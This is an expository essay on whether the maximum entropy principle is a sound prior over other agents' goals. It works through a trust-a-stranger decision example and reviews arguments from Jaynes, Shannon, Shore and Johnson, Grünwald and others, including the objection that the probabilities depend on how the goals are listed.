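# Maximum entropy as a prior over other agents' goals

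## The question and a worked example

The maximum entropy principle is a rule for assigning probabilities. A reasoner who follows it lists the possibilities and adopts the most evenly spread probabilities that agree with what she knows about them. Physicists use it to describe gases and crystals, and it has been used to make decisions about stock control. Whether it also suits the goals of other agents is less settled. An agent here is anything that acts to bring something about (a person, an animal, a firm, a machine), and its goal is what it is trying to bring about. Anyone who has to deal with an agent before seeing much of its behaviour needs a prior, which is a set of starting probabilities for the agent's possible goals.

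It is hard to make decisions without a prior. Edwin Jaynes, the physicist who proposed the maximum entropy principle, pointed out in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that once a decision-maker has settled how bad each mistake would be, how the data arise and what the data are, only the prior is left to choose between the remaining decisions. He added that in some important problems there are no data yet, so the decision depends entirely on the prior. People often face this kind of problem when they meet a stranger.

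### From indifference to maximum entropy

A simpler rule existed long before Jaynes. John Maynard Keynes gave it its current name, the principle of indifference, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Under this principle, a reasoner who knows of no reason to expect one of several alternatives over another should give them equal probabilities. Keynes traced the rule to James Bernoulli and warned that, as it stands, it may lead to contradictions. It also applies only when the reasoner knows nothing that separates the alternatives, so it doesn't help someone who knows a little, such as that some quantity has averaged 0.3 in past cases.

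Maximum entropy extends the rule to people who know a little. For that it needs a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the measure comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For possibilities with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over the whole list and a possibility with probability zero adds nothing. The base of the logarithm only fixes the unit, and the figures here use natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain. For three possibilities with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 it comes to 0.64. For 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 it is 1.04, and for three equal thirds it is log 3, or 1.10, which is as high as three possibilities can go.

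Jaynes's principle is to adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among all those consistent with the prior information. Roughly, his reason is that any other choice would assume something the reasoner does not know. The information has to be "testable", meaning that for any proposed distribution there is a definite procedure for checking whether the two agree. "The average is 0.3" is testable, but a report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100 is not, even if Jones is shrewd. A constraint is a testable condition that the distribution has to satisfy.

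If the only requirement is that the probabilities sum to one, the maximum-entropy distribution over a finite list of n possibilities gives each a probability of 1/n. In any other distribution, some possibility has a probability p that is larger than another's probability q. Moving a tiny amount ε from the larger to the smaller raises the entropy by about ε log(p/q), so the original distribution could not have had the highest entropy. Maximum entropy and indifference therefore give the same answer in this case, and any objection to that answer applies to both.

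With a constraint the answer tilts. If some quantity takes the value fᵢ in possibility i, and the reasoner knows its average, the probabilities that maximise entropy have the form

pᵢ = exp(λfᵢ) / Z

where Z makes them sum to one and λ is whatever number makes the average come out right. When λ is zero the probabilities are equal again. Jaynes's own illustration is an impurity atom that may sit at any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown a moderate preference for certain sites, which he expresses as an average of 0.3 for the cosine of a quantity that depends on position. The resulting λ is 0.63. He then asks how likely the atom is to reflect a passing neutron, and the answer is 0.48, against 0.50 from equal probabilities. Had the average been 0.95, the answer would have dropped to 0.09. So a weak constraint leaves the reasoner close to indifference and a strong one takes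 her a long way from it.

### The stranger

An observer meets a stranger and has to decide whether to trust her. The stranger may intend to help, ignore or harm the observer. Trusting her has a utility of +10 in the first case, +1 in the second and −10 in the third. Refusing has a utility of 0 in every case. The observer knows nothing else, so the maximum entropy prior gives each goal a probability of one third.

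| Goal of the stranger | Prior | Payoff from trusting | Prior × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1/3 | +10 | +3.33 |
| Ignore | 1/3 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Harm | 1/3 | −10 | −3.33 |
| Value estimate | | | +0.33 |

The value estimate, which is the expected payoff of treating the stranger in a given way, is +0.33 for trust and 0 for refusal, so trust is narrowly better. Help and harm are equally likely, and their payoffs are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel. The entire advantage of trusting comes from the middle case, in which the stranger does not care either way.

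A small change in the prior reverses the result. If the probability of being ignored stays at one third and some probability shifts from help to harm, trust is no longer the better choice once the probability of harm passes 35 per cent, less than two percentage points above its starting value. A difference between priors is material if it changes which action has the highest estimated value. Small differences can be material in this example, but with payoffs of +100, +1 and −10 the observer could be quite careless about the prior and still choose well.

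Jaynes is explicit that a prior of this kind describes a state of knowledge, so the figure of one third is not an estimate of the share of strangers who intend harm. An observer who had counted strangers and their intentions would have information to add as a constraint.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Once the stranger does something, the observer can learn from it. The tool is Bayes' rule, which for goals reads

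posterior(goal) ∝ prior(goal) × probability of the behaviour given the goal

The posterior is the observer's probability for the goal after seeing the behaviour, and ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that they sum to one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used this equation to model how people infer one another's goals. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked spots, and asked which spot it was heading for. While the dot's path was close to the shortest route to both A and B, participants gave the two similar probabilities. Once the dot had passed the obstacle, a single step towards A was enough to convince them that it was heading there. In a version where the wall had a gap, participants who saw the dot go round the wall doubted much earlier that it was heading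 for B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model reproduced these judgements closely.

The second factor in the equation needs a behaviour model, which is a set of assumed probabilities for the agent's actions given its goal. Baker and colleagues assumed that an agent usually takes the efficient route and sometimes errs. In the example, the stranger runs after the observer to return a dropped glove. The observer's probabilities for this action, which are invented, are 0.9 if she is helpful, 0.5 if she is indifferent and 0.3 if she is harmful. If the observer starts by giving each goal a probability of one third, the posterior is 53 per cent for help, 29 for ignore and 18 for harm, and the estimated value of trusting her rises from +0.33 to +3.82.

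A more suspicious observer has the same prior but thinks that a stranger who means harm would take care to look kind, and so replaces 0.3 with 0.9. This observer's posterior is 39 per cent for help, 22 per cent for ignore and 39 per cent for harm, and trust is worth +0.22, slightly less than before the observer saw the act with the glove. The two observers differ only in their behaviour models, which therefore account for the whole gap between +3.82 and +0.22.

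Entropy can enter the calculation through either the prior over goals or the model of the agent's behaviour. Both uses appear in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from what it does. A reward function assigns numerical scores to states or actions, and here it represents the agent's goal. In the Bayesian version described in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the prior over reward functions and the behaviour model are separate inputs, so one can change the behaviour model without changing the prior.

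Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, appeal to maximum entropy for their prior over rewards. When they have no other information, they treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from a single distribution. Their appeal to maximum entropy does not determine which distribution to use, and they offer uniform, Gaussian, Laplacian and Beta forms for different problems. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximise entropy over the paths an agent might take, so that paths with equal reward are equally likely and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

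Both papers use the phrase "maximum entropy" and similar formulas, but support for one use doesn't carry over to the other. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and predicted withheld trips better than rival models did. Their result is a good reason to model drivers' choices that way, but no reason to think that, before anyone had looked at the data, a driver was as likely to love motorways as to hate them. Likewise, someone could have an excellent argument for giving help, ignore and harm a probability of one third each and still have no idea how a harmful stranger behaves.

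### Why goals are harder than dice

John Norton explains in *Problems for Probability* that equal probabilities are right for a die because we have made sure that the cube is regular and the roll vigorous, so we know that the mechanism treats the faces alike. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities without such knowledge, whenever we have no reason to favour one outcome over another, so we should hesitate to rely on it. Norton's example is a pair of coins on display. If somebody tossed them fairly, the probability of one head and one tail is one half. If a collector laid them out, she probably wanted to show both sides, so one head and one tail is close to certain. An onlooker who does not know how the coins got there has no knowledge of a mechanism on which to base a probability.

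Goals, like the collector's coins, come from some process. Evolution and upbringing shape what people want from strangers, and training shapes what an animal or machine pursues. A gambler's choice of odds does not affect the dice, but an observer's policy can affect which strangers turn up and what they intend. A swindler, for example, looks for people who trust on thin evidence.

We also can't check the prior by counting, as we could by tallying the faces of a die over a thousand rolls, because we can't observe goals directly and the same behaviour may fit several. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small decision problem in which an agent keeps returning to the same part of its environment, and at least three quite different reward functions would explain this. Ziebart and colleagues note that, in the extreme case where the reward is zero everywhere, every path is optimal, so any behaviour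 is consistent with having no preferences.

Unlike the faces of a die, possible goals have no agreed list. The epigraph to Bas van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference* is Lagrange's remark that the only difficulty lies in enumerating the cases, and for goals that difficulty is large. Baker and colleagues avoided it by marking the three spots in the maze and telling participants that the dot was heading for a goal. Even then, the simplest description, in which each agent has one fixed destination, fitted people's judgements less well than descriptions in which the agent could change its mind or stop somewhere on the way.

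Goals have no natural unit either. Ramachandran and Amir observe that multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the best policy (the rule for what to do in each situation). Two agents whose rewards run up to 1 and 1,000 may therefore behave identically, so an observer who wants to spread probability evenly over all possible rewards has to get the range from something other than behavior.

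These differences lead to three objections to a maximum entropy prior over goals. First, the probabilities depend on how the observer lists the possible goals, so splitting "harm" into "rob" and "injure" changes the probability of "help" even though the observer has learned nothing about the stranger. Second, some goals vary by degree, such as how much weight the stranger gives the observer's welfare relative to her own. A distribution that is uniform over that ratio is not uniform over its inverse. Third, someone has to choose the constraints, so two observers who specify different averages will get different priors from the same principle.

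## The arguments for maximum entropy and what each one covers

Objections about lists, scales and constraints concern an observer's inputs to the maximum entropy principle. How serious they are depends on the reason for maximising entropy. Jaynes gave two reasons, one based on the meaning of uncertainty and one based on counting. Later writers added a proof from axioms and an argument about gambling.

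### Assuming no more than one knows

Jaynes starts from a requirement he thinks nobody could dispute, that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. To meet it, he chooses the distribution that is "maximally noncommittal" about everything the information leaves open. He therefore needs a measure of how noncommittal a distribution is, which he takes from a theorem of Shannon's.

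Shannon set three conditions for a measure of uncertainty. A small change in the probabilities should change the measure only slightly. When all the possibilities are equally likely, a longer list should mean more uncertainty. The remaining condition deals with questions that a person can ask in stages: the total uncertainty should equal the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of whatever is left. An observer could ask whether the stranger means harm and then, if she does not, whether she will help or ignore. With equal thirds this gives

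H(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = H(1/3, 2/3) + 2/3 × H(1/2, 1/2)

or 1.10 = 0.64 + 0.46. The weight of 2/3 is there because the later question comes up only two times in three. Shannon proved that −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the only formula that meets all three conditions, apart from the choice of unit.

The theorem identifies a measure of uncertainty but doesn't show that we should maximise it. Jaynes adds that step, arguing that any other choice would assume too much. His argument is persuasive, but it depends on defining "noncommittal" as "high in entropy", which makes the maximum entropy distribution the least committal by definition. In the everyday sense of the word, an observer who declined to name any single probability of harm would be even less committed.

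Shannon's conditions are not specific to molecules or dice, so the argument applies to goals as well as it applies to anything. But its answer is more useful in some cases than in others. Jaynes warns that the principle gives reliable predictions only of quantities whose distribution is sharply peaked. For gases, the peaks have a typical relative width of about 10⁻¹², because there are so many molecular arrangements to average over. In his crystal example there is much less to average, and the estimate of 0.48 has a standard deviation of 0.35, so he concludes only that the true figure is reasonably likely to lie between 0.13 and 0.83. The same calculation for the stranger gives trust a value of +0.33 with a standard deviation of 8.2. That estimate may accurately summarize what the observer knows, but it is a very poor forecast of what will happen to her.

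### Counting the ways

In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1995) presents a derivation he got from Graham Wallis. Gatterbauer (2025) points out in the lecture slides *Maximum Entropy* that the derivation needs only combinatorics and limits and does not use "uncertainty". The observer imagines dividing her total probability into N equal units and throwing them, blindfolded, into boxes labelled with the possible goals. If the result contradicts something she knows, she empties the boxes and starts again. She then asks which result is most likely.

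The number of ways to get n₁ units in the first box, n₂ in the second and so on is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … nₖ!)

With six units and three goals there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences of throws.

| Units in the three boxes | Entropy | Ways to get this result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.10 | 90 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.01 | 60 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 30 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0.69 | 20 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.64 | 15 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 6 |
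| 6, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

With six units, the even split can arise in 90 ways and 3, 2, 1 in 60, which is only a small difference. But with 60 units, 20, 20, 20 has 163 times as many ways as 30, 20, 10, and with 600 units the factor exceeds 10²². As N grows, log W divided by N approaches the entropy, so the distribution with the most ways is the one with the highest entropy. This still holds under constraints, because they only rule out some of the results.

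Jaynes applied the same arithmetic to the results of a repeated experiment. If the reasoner has included every constraint that operates in the experiment, the maximum entropy distribution is by far the most likely to be observed. If the observed distribution repeatedly differs from it, she has missed a constraint. His example is Willard Gibbs's method in physics, which gave the wrong heat capacities around 1900. The missing constraint, which quantum theory later explained, was that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes concludes that the principle is most useful when its predictions fail, because the failure shows that a constraint is missing.

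All this depends on the blindfolded throws being fair. If each unit had a 60 per cent chance of landing in "help", 30 in "ignore" and 10 in "harm", the most common result would be close to those percentages. Grendar and Grendar (2000), in *What is the question that MaxEnt answers?*, show that in the limit of large numbers, maximum entropy picks out the frequencies that a uniform source is most likely to produce. Cosma Shalizi argues in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) that the method works as a short cut for exact probability calculations in special circumstances, and has nothing to do with "inductive logic".

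The argument also depends on what one counts. *Combinatorial Information Theory* derives Shannon's entropy from the formula for W, and derives other entropies for systems that need a different count. If the observer ignores the order of the throws and counts each way of filling the boxes once, six units give 28 results, and the even split has no advantage over the others.

The counting argument assumes a fair throw, which the mechanics of molecules may give a physicist good grounds to accept. Strangers don't get their goals from a fair throw, and an observer who assumes they do has already assumed indifference between the goals. She also can't count goals to check her predictions, so she can't learn from failed ones as Gibbs's successors did. I would therefore use the counting argument for goals only to illustrate what high entropy means.

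### Consistency

In 1968 Jaynes thought that somebody could probably prove that only Shannon's formula would do, and John Shore and Rodney Johnson published such a proof in 1980. They started from the principle that a method of inference should give the same answer however it takes the same information into account, and turned this into four axioms, which *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) reviews. Uniqueness requires a single answer. Invariance requires that the answer not depend on the coordinates. Subset independence requires that an observer who learns something about harmful strangers alone reach the same conclusions whether she considers them separately or as part of the full list. System independence is a similar requirement for separate systems, such as two strangers.

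System independence is the main requirement that separates maximum entropy from rival rules. Suppose the observer knows that each of two strangers has a 20 per cent chance of meaning harm, and knows nothing about any connection between them. Maximum entropy puts the chance that both mean harm at 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. A rival rule picks the distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Like maximum entropy, it gives equal probabilities when there are no constraints, but for this pair it puts the chance that both mean harm at zero. The observer would have to conclude that if one stranger is dangerous, the other certainly isn't. *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (2020) objects to rival entropies because they break the multiplication rule for independent events in this way when no data link the events.

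Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, replies that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He shows that a whole family of rules satisfies the reasonable part of the axioms. These rules maximise the Rényi entropies,

R = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

where α is a positive number that the user chooses. Shannon's entropy is the limit as α approaches 1, and the rule about squares is the case α = 2. If the observer knows that the two strangers are independent, the rule about squares also gives 4 per cent, whether she treats them together or one at a time. So it is consistent in the ordinary sense. It parts company with maximum entropy only when she does not know whether they are connected. To rule it out, Shore and Johnson need her to treat the strangers as independent in that case too, which is a substantive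 assumption about how to handle ignorance.

The dispute continues. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) finds that the axioms admit a one-parameter class of entropies, but *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases* argues that Rényi's measure violates both independence axioms. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises practitioners not to use Shannon's form for strongly correlated systems, and *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes another axiom, which rules out every family it considers except the Rényi entropies.

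For a single stranger and no constraints, Shannon's entropy and the rule about squares both give equal thirds. With constraints, they differ slightly. If the observer knows that trusting such strangers yields +4 on average, Shannon's entropy gives a 16 per cent chance of harm and the rule about squares gives 14. The assumption of independence matters more. Strangers who travel together often want the same thing, and if these two always do, the chance that both mean harm rises from 4 per cent to 20. An observer who is safe as long as one of them is decent is then five times as likely to be in danger.

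Anyone who accepts the axioms must also assume that the constraints contain everything she knows. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, stresses this condition and shows how easily it fails. For example, if someone reports that a biased coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, maximum entropy gives 0.6, the permitted value nearest to one half. Most people would say about 0.75, because whoever gave the range had probably tossed the coin, seen about 75 per cent heads and allowed a margin on each side. They are using the fact that they received this particular report, which the constraint doesn't include.

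Much of what people know about one another's goals comes from reports of this kind. If a mutual friend puts the chance that the stranger means harm between 5 and 20 per cent, maximum entropy gives 20 per cent, the top of that range. The axioms can't show that this is a mistake, since they concern agreement between methods. In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, Shalizi makes this point about a related set of axioms by Imre Csiszár. The theorems describe the methods that obey the axioms, but don't guarantee that the resulting inferences are accurate.

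### A game against nature

In 1979 the mathematician Flemming Topsøe found a justification that does guarantee something about results. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, give a short proof and extend the result. A forecaster announces a probability q(x) for every possibility x. The outcome comes from a distribution P. The forecaster knows only that P belongs to Γ, the set of distributions that satisfy the constraints. If x happens, she loses −log q(x), which is called logarithmic loss. The loss is zero if q(x) is one, and it grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero.

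The minimax theorem for this game is

min over q of max over P in Γ of E_P[−log q(X)] = max over P in Γ of min over q of E_P[−log q(X)] = H(P*)

where E_P is the average when outcomes follow P, and P* is the maximum entropy distribution in Γ. On the left the forecaster chooses first and guards against the worst P. In the middle Nature chooses first. The two values are equal, and P* is the best choice for both players.

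The proof is short when the constraint fixes the average of some quantity f at F. The maximum entropy probabilities then have the form exp(λf)/Z, so a forecaster who announces them loses log Z − λf(x) when the outcome is x. Every distribution in Γ has the same average F, so her expected loss is log Z − λF, which equals H(P*), whichever distribution Nature picks. Any other forecast has a larger worst-case expected loss, because its expected loss exceeds H(P*) when Nature picks P*.

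With three goals and no constraints, a forecaster who gives each goal a probability of one third loses 1.10 whatever the stranger intends. If she instead gives one half to helping and one quarter to each of the other goals, she loses 0.69 when the stranger intends to help and 1.39 otherwise, so her worst-case loss is higher.

Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, explains logarithmic loss through repeated betting. Suppose a lottery has three outcomes, and a ticket on any of them costs 1 and pays 3 if it wins. A gambler who splits her capital equally among the outcomes always gets it back. If she puts half on one outcome and a quarter on each of the others, each round multiplies her capital by 1.5 or 0.75. When the outcomes are equally likely, she breaks even on average in a single round, but loses about 5.5 per cent a round in the long run if she keeps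 reinvesting. Over many rounds, her wealth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier, and the maximum entropy split guarantees the best worst-case growth. In a single round, a gambler who knew the probabilities and wanted the highest expected winnings would put everything on the likeliest outcome.

Grünwald concludes that the maximum entropy distribution is first of all a strategy for this game. It may be wrong about the world and still be useful for some purposes, and he grades its uses from completely safe to completely untrustworthy. A use is safe when every distribution that fits the constraints gives the same answer, which happens exactly when the quantity of interest is a constant plus fixed multiples of the constrained quantities. For example, an observer who knows that trust has an average payoff of +4 can rely on that figure whatever the other details, but she already knows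 it and doesn't need maximum entropy to find it.

Suppose she knows instead that the chance of harm is 10 per cent. Maximum entropy divides the remaining 90 per cent equally between help and ignore, which gives trust an expected payoff of +3.95. But the payoff would be −0.10 if every harmless stranger ignored her and +8 if they all helped, and both cases fit the constraint. She knows nothing about how the 90 per cent is split between help and ignore. Unless something like the symmetry of a die singles out a natural reference measure, Grünwald regards any particular guess in such a case as basically arbitrary and would not use maximum entropy at all.

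### Why the guarantee does not reach the trust decision

An observer deciding whether to trust a stranger does not state probabilities, and her losses (counting gains as negative losses) are not logarithmic.

| Goal of the stranger | Logarithmic loss from announcing thirds | Loss from trusting | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1.10 | −10 | 0 |
| Ignore | 1.10 | −1 | 0 |
| Harm | 1.10 | +10 | 0 |

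The first column of figures is constant, which protects the forecaster. Trusting has no such protection, because with no constraints it can lose as much as 10, while refusing never loses anything. So the worst-case reasoning that favours equal thirds in the forecasting game favours refusing here, although an observer who acts on equal thirds will trust.

Grünwald and Dawid repair the mismatch by giving each decision problem its own entropy, defined as the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve if she knows the distribution. Under certain regularity conditions, the distribution that maximises this entropy leads to the choice with the lowest worst-case expected loss. For logarithmic loss, this entropy is Shannon's. For the trust decision, it is −0.33 when the three possibilities are equally likely and 0 wherever trusting is no better than not trusting. A distribution under which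 the stranger is certain to do harm therefore maximises this entropy, even though its Shannon entropy is zero.

The observer may think worst-case reasoning is too cautious, and Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that it has problems. She would still have to refuse at a 10 per cent chance of harm, because the other 90 per cent might all ignore her and leave her 0.10 worse off. But if she rejects worst-case reasoning for that reason, she can no longer use the minimax theorem to defend equal thirds.

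Repeated dealings don't by themselves make the gambler's argument apply to the observer. The gambler can spread her stake over all the outcomes, but the observer can't buy a bet that pays if the stranger turns out to be harmful. Grünwald and Dawid also assume that Nature's choice doesn't depend on the decision-maker's action. That is reasonable for a lottery but not for a swindler, who can adapt to what the decision-maker does.

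The theorem also requires a set of distributions that contains every mixture of its members, and knowledge about people does not always give such a set. In Grünwald's example, the probability of some event is either 0.1 or 0.95. The observer might be in this position if she knew that the stranger belonged to one of two groups, one mostly harmless and the other mostly dangerous. The maximum entropy choice is 0.1, because it is closer to one half. If the truth is 0.95, her expected logarithmic loss is 2.19, whereas a forecast of 0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.69 in either case. Grünwald calls 0.1 a dangerous guess and prefers 0.5.

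Together, the four arguments support a way of spreading belief once someone has chosen the possibilities, the reference measure and the constraints. None of the arguments supplies these inputs. Jaynes leaves it to the user to make sure that the equations include all the relevant information, and he says that nothing in the mathematics can show whether they do.

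## Listing the goals an agent might have

Before an observer can assign probabilities to an agent's possible goals, she needs a partition, which is a list of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case. When she knows nothing else, maximum entropy gives every item on the list the same probability, so the choice of list determines the probabilities.

Grünwald gives an example with three outcomes. Mr X can tell all three apart and gives each a probability of 1/3. Mrs Y can't distinguish the second outcome from the third, so her list has two items, "1" and "2 or 3", and she gives each of them 1/2. Both have applied the rule correctly, but they give outcome 1 different probabilities.

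The same thing happens with the stranger. Suppose it occurs to the observer that a stranger who means harm might want either to rob her or to sabotage her work. She now has four goals with a probability of one quarter each, and two of them are harmful. Or suppose it occurs to her that some people help out of kindness and others to improve their reputation. If every kind of help is still worth +10 and every kind of harm −10, her estimates come out like this:

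| List of goals | Chance of harm | Value of trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Help, ignore, harm | 33% | +0.33 |
| Help, ignore, robbery, sabotage | 50% | −2.25 |
| Kindness, reputation-seeking, ignore, harm | 25% | +2.75 |
| Kindness, reputation-seeking, ignore, robbery, sabotage | 40% | +0.20 |
| Harmless, harm | 50% | −2.25 |

(In the last row, she assumes that a harmless stranger is equally likely to help and to ignore her.) The observer refuses in the second and last rows and trusts in the others, although she knows the same things about the stranger throughout. In general, if the list has h kinds of help, i kinds of ignoring and d kinds of harm, trusting is worth

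(10h + i − 10d) / (h + i + d)

If she lists ignoring as one item, she will refuse if she lists just one more kind of harm than of help. Her estimate approaches −10 as she divides harm into more kinds, and +10 as she does the same for help. She could reach almost any conclusion by choosing which category to divide more finely.

A constraint reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Without one, splitting harm into two goals raises the chance of harm from 33 to 50 per cent. If the observer knows that trusting such strangers yields +4 on average, the same split raises it from 16 to 19 per cent.

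Mrs Y can get back to Mr X's answer without changing her list. She gives "2 or 3" a weight of 2 and "1" a weight of 1, and then maximises entropy relative to those weights:

H = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the weight of item i, and the weights together are the reference measure. With no constraints, the probabilities are proportional to the weights, so outcome 1 again gets 1/3. An observer who lists robbery and sabotage separately can likewise give each half a unit of weight, and trust is still worth +0.33. Choosing a list is therefore equivalent to choosing weights.

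Grünwald thinks the choice of list is a problem only when nothing like a die's symmetry picks out a natural one. In his gambling game, whoever runs the lottery fixes the weights by setting the odds. No one sets such odds on another agent's goals, and it is hard to say which goals would correspond to the faces of a die.

### Whether a new list is new knowledge

Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, denies that maximum entropy is at fault when its probabilities change with how the possibilities are listed. He discusses an example that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used against the principle. If the possibilities are the six faces of a die, maximum entropy gives a 1/6 chance that it lands with 1 on top. Seidenfeld also describes the die by what an onlooker sees, which is the number on top and whether it is less than, equal to or greater than the sum of the visible side faces. By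 his count there are 14 such views, and only one has a 1 on top, so maximum entropy now gives a chance of 1/14.

Paris replies that the list of 14 views leaves out the common knowledge that the six faces are alike. Someone who knew only that exactly one of 14 things would happen should give each a probability of 1/14. That answer would be sensible for a 14-sided solid of unknown shape, and the six-item list would then be misleading. The critic states only part of the knowledge, then adds the rest afterward to make the answer look silly. Paris adds that if the problem statement should include the comparison with the side faces, it should also include the parallel comparisons for every other way of numbering the faces. With all of them included, the chance of a 1 returns to 1/6. He and Alena Vencovská had argued this at length in 1997.

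This seems right as a defence of the mathematics. Maximum entropy doesn't account for "robbery" and "sabotage" both being kinds of harm unless the observer includes that fact, and even then it doesn't keep the total for harm at one third unless she includes that as well. His remark about renumbering also suggests that if she divides harm in two, she should divide help and ignoring in two as well, which returns the value of trusting to +0.33.

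The repair works for the die because the faces are interchangeable. It is much less clear that kinds of help match kinds of harm one for one. Being ignored doesn't obviously come in two kinds, and if the observer doesn't divide it, she gets the +0.20 in the table. She also knew all along that robbery and sabotage were both possible. So on Paris's view, she made different claims with her two lists about which possibilities are on a par, and she had no grounds for either claim. Paris concedes that writing down everything one knows is a serious difficulty for everyday uses of maximum entropy, and reasoning about goals is one of those uses.

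### What a rule could do without a list

A rule that always returns a single probability for each item, and ignores what the items are called, cannot give the same answer for every list. Given the list "harm, no harm", it must assign harm a probability of 1/2, because swapping the names changes nothing. Given "harm, help, ignore", it must assign harm 1/3 for the same reason. This suggests that it would be hard to find a better rule whose answer doesn't depend on the list.

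*Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (Halpern and Koller, 2004) proves a much more general result, that any inference procedure that is independent of representation and ignores irrelevant information is essentially logical entailment. In the paper, an inference procedure selects from the probability distributions that fit what one knows, then accepts whatever is true of all those selected. Maximum entropy usually selects just one. Entailment, the most cautious procedure, selects all of them and so accepts only what the premises guarantee.

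The exact result depends on how one defines independence. The first definition requires that conclusions about one set of possibilities stay the same when new vocabulary is added that is linked to the old but doesn't restrict it. Every procedure that meets this definition behaves essentially like entailment. The second definition requires only that inferences still hold after translation from one description to another. Some less trivial procedures meet it, but even these reduce to entailment when the premises contain only certainties, such as "The stranger has exactly one of these three goals." That premise entails only that the chance of harm is between 0 and 1 and the value of trusting is between −10 and +10.

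Halpern and Koller also show that independence of representation is incompatible with even a weak default assumption that unrelated things are independent. Shore and Johnson's axioms, which are used to justify maximum entropy, include such an assumption. An observer who keeps that axiom therefore can't also require answers that don't depend on her list of goals.

As a compromise, Halpern and Koller propose procedures whose answers stay the same under some changes of description. In one of their examples, an object may or may not be colourful. If "colourful" is the only word in the vocabulary, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If "colourful" means "red or blue or green", and each colour is a separate yes-or-no question, seven of the eight combinations count as colourful and the probability is 7/8. They would like a procedure to give the same answer after this sort of rewording,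 but see no need for it to do so after one that turns "red" into "sparrow". An observer could likewise insist that dividing harm into kinds must never change its total probability. She would first have to decide, without help from the theorem, that harm, help and ignoring are the categories whose totals stay fixed.

### Looking for the basic possibilities

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, offers a principled way to choose, which is to assign equal probabilities at the most basic level of explanation, to the possibilities that explain the others. Suppose somebody draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue and green ones, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Most people would say that red has a probability of 1/3, though one could argue for 1/2 because the lamp is either on or off. Huemer's restriction explains the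 choice of 1/3. The marble's colour determines the state of the lamp, so the equal probabilities go to the colours.

Under his restriction, the observer is indifferent between goals, not between actions. If the observer lists three possible goals for a stranger, and only the helpful one would lead her to return a dropped glove, the chance that she returns it is 1/3. It would be wrong to put the chance at 1/2 on the grounds that she will either return it or not.

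The restriction is less help in deciding which goals to list. Huemer counts a specific property as prior to the general one it falls under, because a thing has the general property in virtue of having the specific one. Intending robbery, for example, makes it true that a stranger intends harm. So the observer should list robbery and sabotage separately, but then she should also separate the theft of a phone from the theft of a purse, and the list has no obvious end. Huemer also counts causes as prior to effects, and goals have causes. Suppose four circumstances are equally likely: the stranger has quarrelled with the observer, which leads to harm; owes her a favour, which leads to help; has a job that requires assisting her, which also leads to help; or has none of these connections with her, which leads to indifference. Trust is then worth +2.75. But the observer could have divided the circumstances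 differently, just as she could the goals.

Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, argues that rival lists often lie at the same level of explanation, so Huemer's restriction can't be used to choose between them. He gives the example of a playing card, which could be listed as either "three of clubs" or "some other card", though the second item covers 51 possibilities as specific as the first. This suggests that each item on a list should break down into the same number of most specific possibilities. The four suits pass that test, with 13 cards each. The observer can't apply it to help, ignore and harm because she has no idea how to count the most specific goals under each heading.

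Smithson thinks even this test isn't enough, because it would settle a dispute about what kind of laws govern the world in favor of one kind merely because more laws of that kind are possible. He therefore also requires some parameter that varies uniformly across the whole list. He notes that psychological laws have no such parameter, and it is hard to imagine one for human purposes. On his account, the observer could not legitimately apply indifference to goals.

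Making the list as fine as possible doesn't help either, because an observer who treats every combination as equally likely learns nothing about the cases she hasn't seen. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, of which somebody has seen 100, all black. If each raven can be black or white and every combination of colours for the rest is equally likely, the chance that all the ravens are black is one in 2⁹⁰⁰, and each unseen raven is still as likely to be white as black. Similarly, an observer who expects to meet a stranger ten times might list every sequence of kind and unkind treatment, which gives 1,024 equally likely sequences. After nine kind meetings two sequences remain, and the chance of kindness at the tenth is still one half.

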